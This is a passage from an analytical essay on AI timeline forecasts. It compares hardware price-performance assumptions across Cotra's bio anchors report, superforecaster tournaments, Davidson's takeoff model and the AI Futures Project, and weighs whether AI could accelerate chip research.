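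Hadshar's post compares Cotra's inputs with forecasts from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. About 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered each of the relevant questions. Their median forecasts implied 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, then a doubling every 4.1 years until 2050. The most optimistic and most pessimistic sets of forecasts implied doubling times of 2.6 and 7.5 years.

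Much of the long-run disagreement was about new technologies. Cotra thought something like optical computing would probably keep prices falling, while many superforecasters gave more weight to physical limits, rising research difficulty and the risk of a war over Taiwan. Some forecasts of price-performance were lower because a few forecasters used old data and predicted future prices above what buyers were already paying.

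Putting the superforecasters' medians for prices, spending and algorithms into Cotra's model lowered the probability that developers could afford transformative AI by 2050 from 46% to about 20%, and moved the median date from around 2050 to around 2090. Spending contributed more to these changes than hardware prices did. Between 2025 and 2050, the two doubling times for FLOP per dollar produce gains of about 1,000-fold and 70-fold, a 15-fold gap. Spending in this comparison doubled every 2.5 years under Cotra's input and every 8.4 years under the superforecasters' median, a gap of about 130-fold over the same period.

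The superforecasters also started from much lower spending than Cotra. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra had assumed $1 billion for 2025. The discussion below Crox's post cites an Epoch AI estimate of $400 million for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. By that estimate, Cotra's figure was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters' was too low by a factor of about 11.

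The table puts the hardware assumptions in the same units. The starting values are only roughly comparable, because some are based on rental prices and others on purchase prices. Carey's starting value comes from an estimate that AlphaGo Zero's final training run cost about $3 million.

| Forecast | Starting FLOP per dollar | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, slow case | 5 × 10¹⁶ (2017) | 21% | 3.6 |
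| Carey, fast case | 5 × 10¹⁶ (2017) | 78% | 1.2 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 1 × 10¹⁷ (2020) | 32% | 2.5 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 9 × 10¹⁷ (2020) | 32% | 2.5 |
| Lohn and Musser, first step | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ (2021) | 0% | None |
| Lohn and Musser, falling prices | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ (2021) | 19% to 41% | 4 to 2 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 18% | 4.1 |
| Crox | Not given | 35% to 60% | 2.3 to 1.5 |
| Measured, NVIDIA GPUs in FP16, 2007–2025 | | 41% | 2.0 |
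| Measured, AI chips sold, 2023–2025 | | 49% | 1.7 |

Growth since 2023 has been faster than the most optimistic superforecaster trend, which works out to 31% a year. But the superforecasters' question covered 26 years, and their forecasts could still be right if prices fall slowly enough in the 2030s and 2040s.

### When the doubling time matters

Whether hardware price-performance doubles every 2.5 years or every 5 years makes little difference to the early years of a forecast but a large difference to the later ones.

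| Years ahead | Gain, doubling every 2.5 years | Gain, doubling every 5 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.5 |
| 10 | 16-fold | 4-fold | 4 |
| 20 | 256-fold | 16-fold | 16 |
| 30 | 4,096-fold | 64-fold | 64 |

How much the choice of hardware trend changes the forecast date of a future AI system depends on how fast spending on training grows. If spending grows 3.6-fold a year, computation grows tenfold in 1.5 years with the faster hardware trend and in 1.6 years with the slower one, a difference of less than two months. Once spending can grow only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, the same increase takes 7.5 years with the faster trend and 13.7 years with the slower one, a difference of more than six years.

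That change could come fairly soon. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a training run would rise from $400 million in 2025 to about $300 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in roughly seven years. Crox expects the slowdown to begin earlier, because developers would also need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips to serve each new model to customers. Epoch AI warned in 2022 that once budgets grow only with the economy, computation may take much longer to double than the 20 months typical before deep learning. If FLOP per dollar doubled every 2.5 years and the economy grew 3% a year, computation would double every 27 months.

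*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) recounts an objection to Cotra's report by the blogger Nostalgebraist, who called its model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. If it continues for long enough, developers can eventually afford almost any amount of computation. The article replies that transformative AI now seems likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption turned out not to matter much. Both views can be right, because the objection applies to the model's forecasts for the second half of the century but has little force if rising budgets and better algorithms produce transformative AI sooner.

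The biggest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten finds that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built on Cotra's report in 2023, were close on spending and hardware prices but assumed that algorithms improved about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate gives a 14-fold gain and the second a 59,000-fold gain, a larger gap than any plausible mistake about hardware prices could have produced.

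The same article cites Marius Hobbhahn's criticism that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave the hardware price trend a single doubling time instead of a distribution that changes over time. Epoch AI's later scenarios for large models differ in investment but not in price-performance, which is sensible for a forecast covering only a few years.

### Davidson's takeoff model

In Cotra's model, the price of computation falls at a fixed rate whatever happens in AI. Davidson's model makes hardware progress depend on the capital, labor and computation that go into chip research. AI systems can supply some of the labor, so better AI leads to better chips, which developers use to train still better AI. Algorithms improve through the same kind of feedback in this model.

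The original version predicted that AI would be able to do all the work in the economy around 2040. Crox first replaced the original growth rates with Epoch AI's, which moved the date to late 2034. Crox then estimated that the best models of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would take much less computation than Davidson had thought. With both changes, the date became late 2028.

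Hardware prices contributed little to the shift. Under Crox's estimates, effective compute must grow by a factor of 200,000 from its late 2024 level, which takes 4.9 years at twelvefold growth a year. Raising hardware progress from 35% to 60% a year would shorten this by about four months. Crox also tested a case where semiconductor spending grows 40% a year instead of 19% once society recognizes what AI can do, and this too would shorten the time by about four months.

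Hardware prices become important in this model only around the time of full automation. In Crox's central scenario, people still do most of the important research in 2026 and 2027. Once AI does more than 80% of it, in 2028, hardware efficiency rises by about four orders of magnitude in two years, and algorithms improve by six or seven.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, places its model in the same line of work as Cotra's and Davidson's. Like theirs, the model relates AI abilities to effective compute, so cheaper hardware still brings forecast dates forward. But the group now bases its forecasts on what AI systems can do instead of on the brain. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates the effective compute needed to automate coding from evidence such as how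 much AI speeds up software engineers and how much revenue it earns.

The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), depends even less on hardware prices. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. The group starts from this estimate and infers that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speedup. It now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

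Most of their simple methods extend recent trends in how useful AI is for research, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks it automates. Hardware prices affect these trends only indirectly. If hardware price-performance doubled every 5 years instead of every 2.5, then over the 14 months from the update to the end of 2027, developers would end up with about 15% less computation for the same budget. With effective compute growing more than tenfold a year, they would make up the difference in under a month.

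Hardware prices will become important again if the forecast proves too early and progress continues at an ordinary pace into the 2030s. If the forecast is right, forecasters will have to estimate how much large numbers of AI researchers could improve chips.

### Whether AI will speed up hardware progress

Cotra's 2022 update mentions two ways in which AI could make computation cheaper faster than the past trend: profits from AI could pay for more chip research, and AI systems could do some of it themselves. As an argument for a steeper price trend, this needs four premises:

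1. AI will do a large share of the research that improves chips.
2. More research will make FLOP per dollar grow faster.
3. The results will reach buyers quickly.
4. Chips still have enough room to improve.

**AI labor.** The evidence for the first premise comes mostly from software. Writing and testing code gives quick feedback, and AI companies have plenty of examples to train on. A commenter on Cotra's update argued that a shortage of human labor holds back hardware development, which would make AI labor valuable there. But the commenter also noted that much hardware work is private, which leaves models less to learn from. NVIDIA and TSMC could train models on their own records, though a speedup at Anthropic doesn't show that AI would be as useful at those companies.

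**Returns to research.** Past data suggest that extra research has large effects. Bloom and colleagues measured an 18-fold rise in chip research, or about four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore went with about five doublings of transistors.

If that relationship held and AI multiplied research effort tenfold, then by a rough calculation chips would improve about 32-fold in a year and a half, compared with 1.7-fold under Moore's law. Research effort grew by about 7% a year, so all past research equals roughly 15 years of work at the current pace. At ten times that pace, the industry would repeat that amount in a year and a half, doubling cumulative research.

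The calculation is optimistic in at least two ways. It uses transistors per chip, which rose much faster than computation per dollar has risen recently. It also assumes that research needs only labor, but researchers need laboratories and test wafers too. If labor and equipment mattered equally, and labor grew tenfold while equipment stayed fixed, total effort might rise by the square root of ten, or about 3.2-fold. Doubling cumulative research would then take almost five years.

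**Time to build.** The main objection concerns the third premise. A new manufacturing process takes TSMC five to seven years, but Davidson's model allows only one year between designing new hardware and producing it. AI can analyze experiments faster, but wafers still have to go through hundreds of production steps, which takes time. Crox also acknowledges that automating the construction of chip factories would require large numbers of robots.

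Suppose a new process takes six years, with two spent on thinking and design and four on experiments, construction and setup. AI that did the thinking and design ten times faster would cut the total to 4.2 years, but speeding up that part alone could never cut it below four.

Defenders of the argument have two good replies. First, a long wait can still be followed by fast growth. Manufacturers work on several generations at once, so if AI improved all of them, the gains would arrive late but could then come quickly. This reply is weaker when engineers need production experience with one generation before they can finish the next. Second, much of the progress in AI chips, such as NVIDIA's gains from tensor cores, comes from better design and doesn't need a new manufacturing process.

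Chip factories are also getting more expensive. In the discussion of *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, one reader argues that progress would have to slow about sixfold to keep the cost of factories at a constant share of the economy. If new factories had been doubling FLOP per dollar every three and a half years, it would then double only about every twenty years. This is probably too pessimistic for AI chips, because silicon makes up so little of their price. The argument is stronger against long extrapolations that depend on transistors continuing to shrink.

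**Room to improve.** The fourth premise strengthens the time objection, because the largest gains are the least likely to arrive within two years. Without new factories, better designs might get up to ten times more computation from the same transistors. The 10,000-fold gain in Crox's scenario is far beyond that. It also exceeds the efficiency limit of ordinary chips, so it would probably take new kinds of device, which would need new equipment and factories.

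The superforecasters' price trend implies only about a 70-fold gain in price-performance over 25 years. They gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, so their price forecast mostly describes a world in which AI never takes over chip research, whereas Crox's scenario assumes it does. Averaging the two would produce a trend that neither side expects. A forecaster can instead assign a separate probability to rapid automation of chip research. Within that scenario, the forecast can include a moderate gain from better designs in the first few years and a larger one once new factories open.

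Even a large speedup would have little effect on when AI first automates most research, because it would begin only once that automation was well under way. It would have more effect on how much computation is available in the following years, when developers may no longer be able to increase their budgets.
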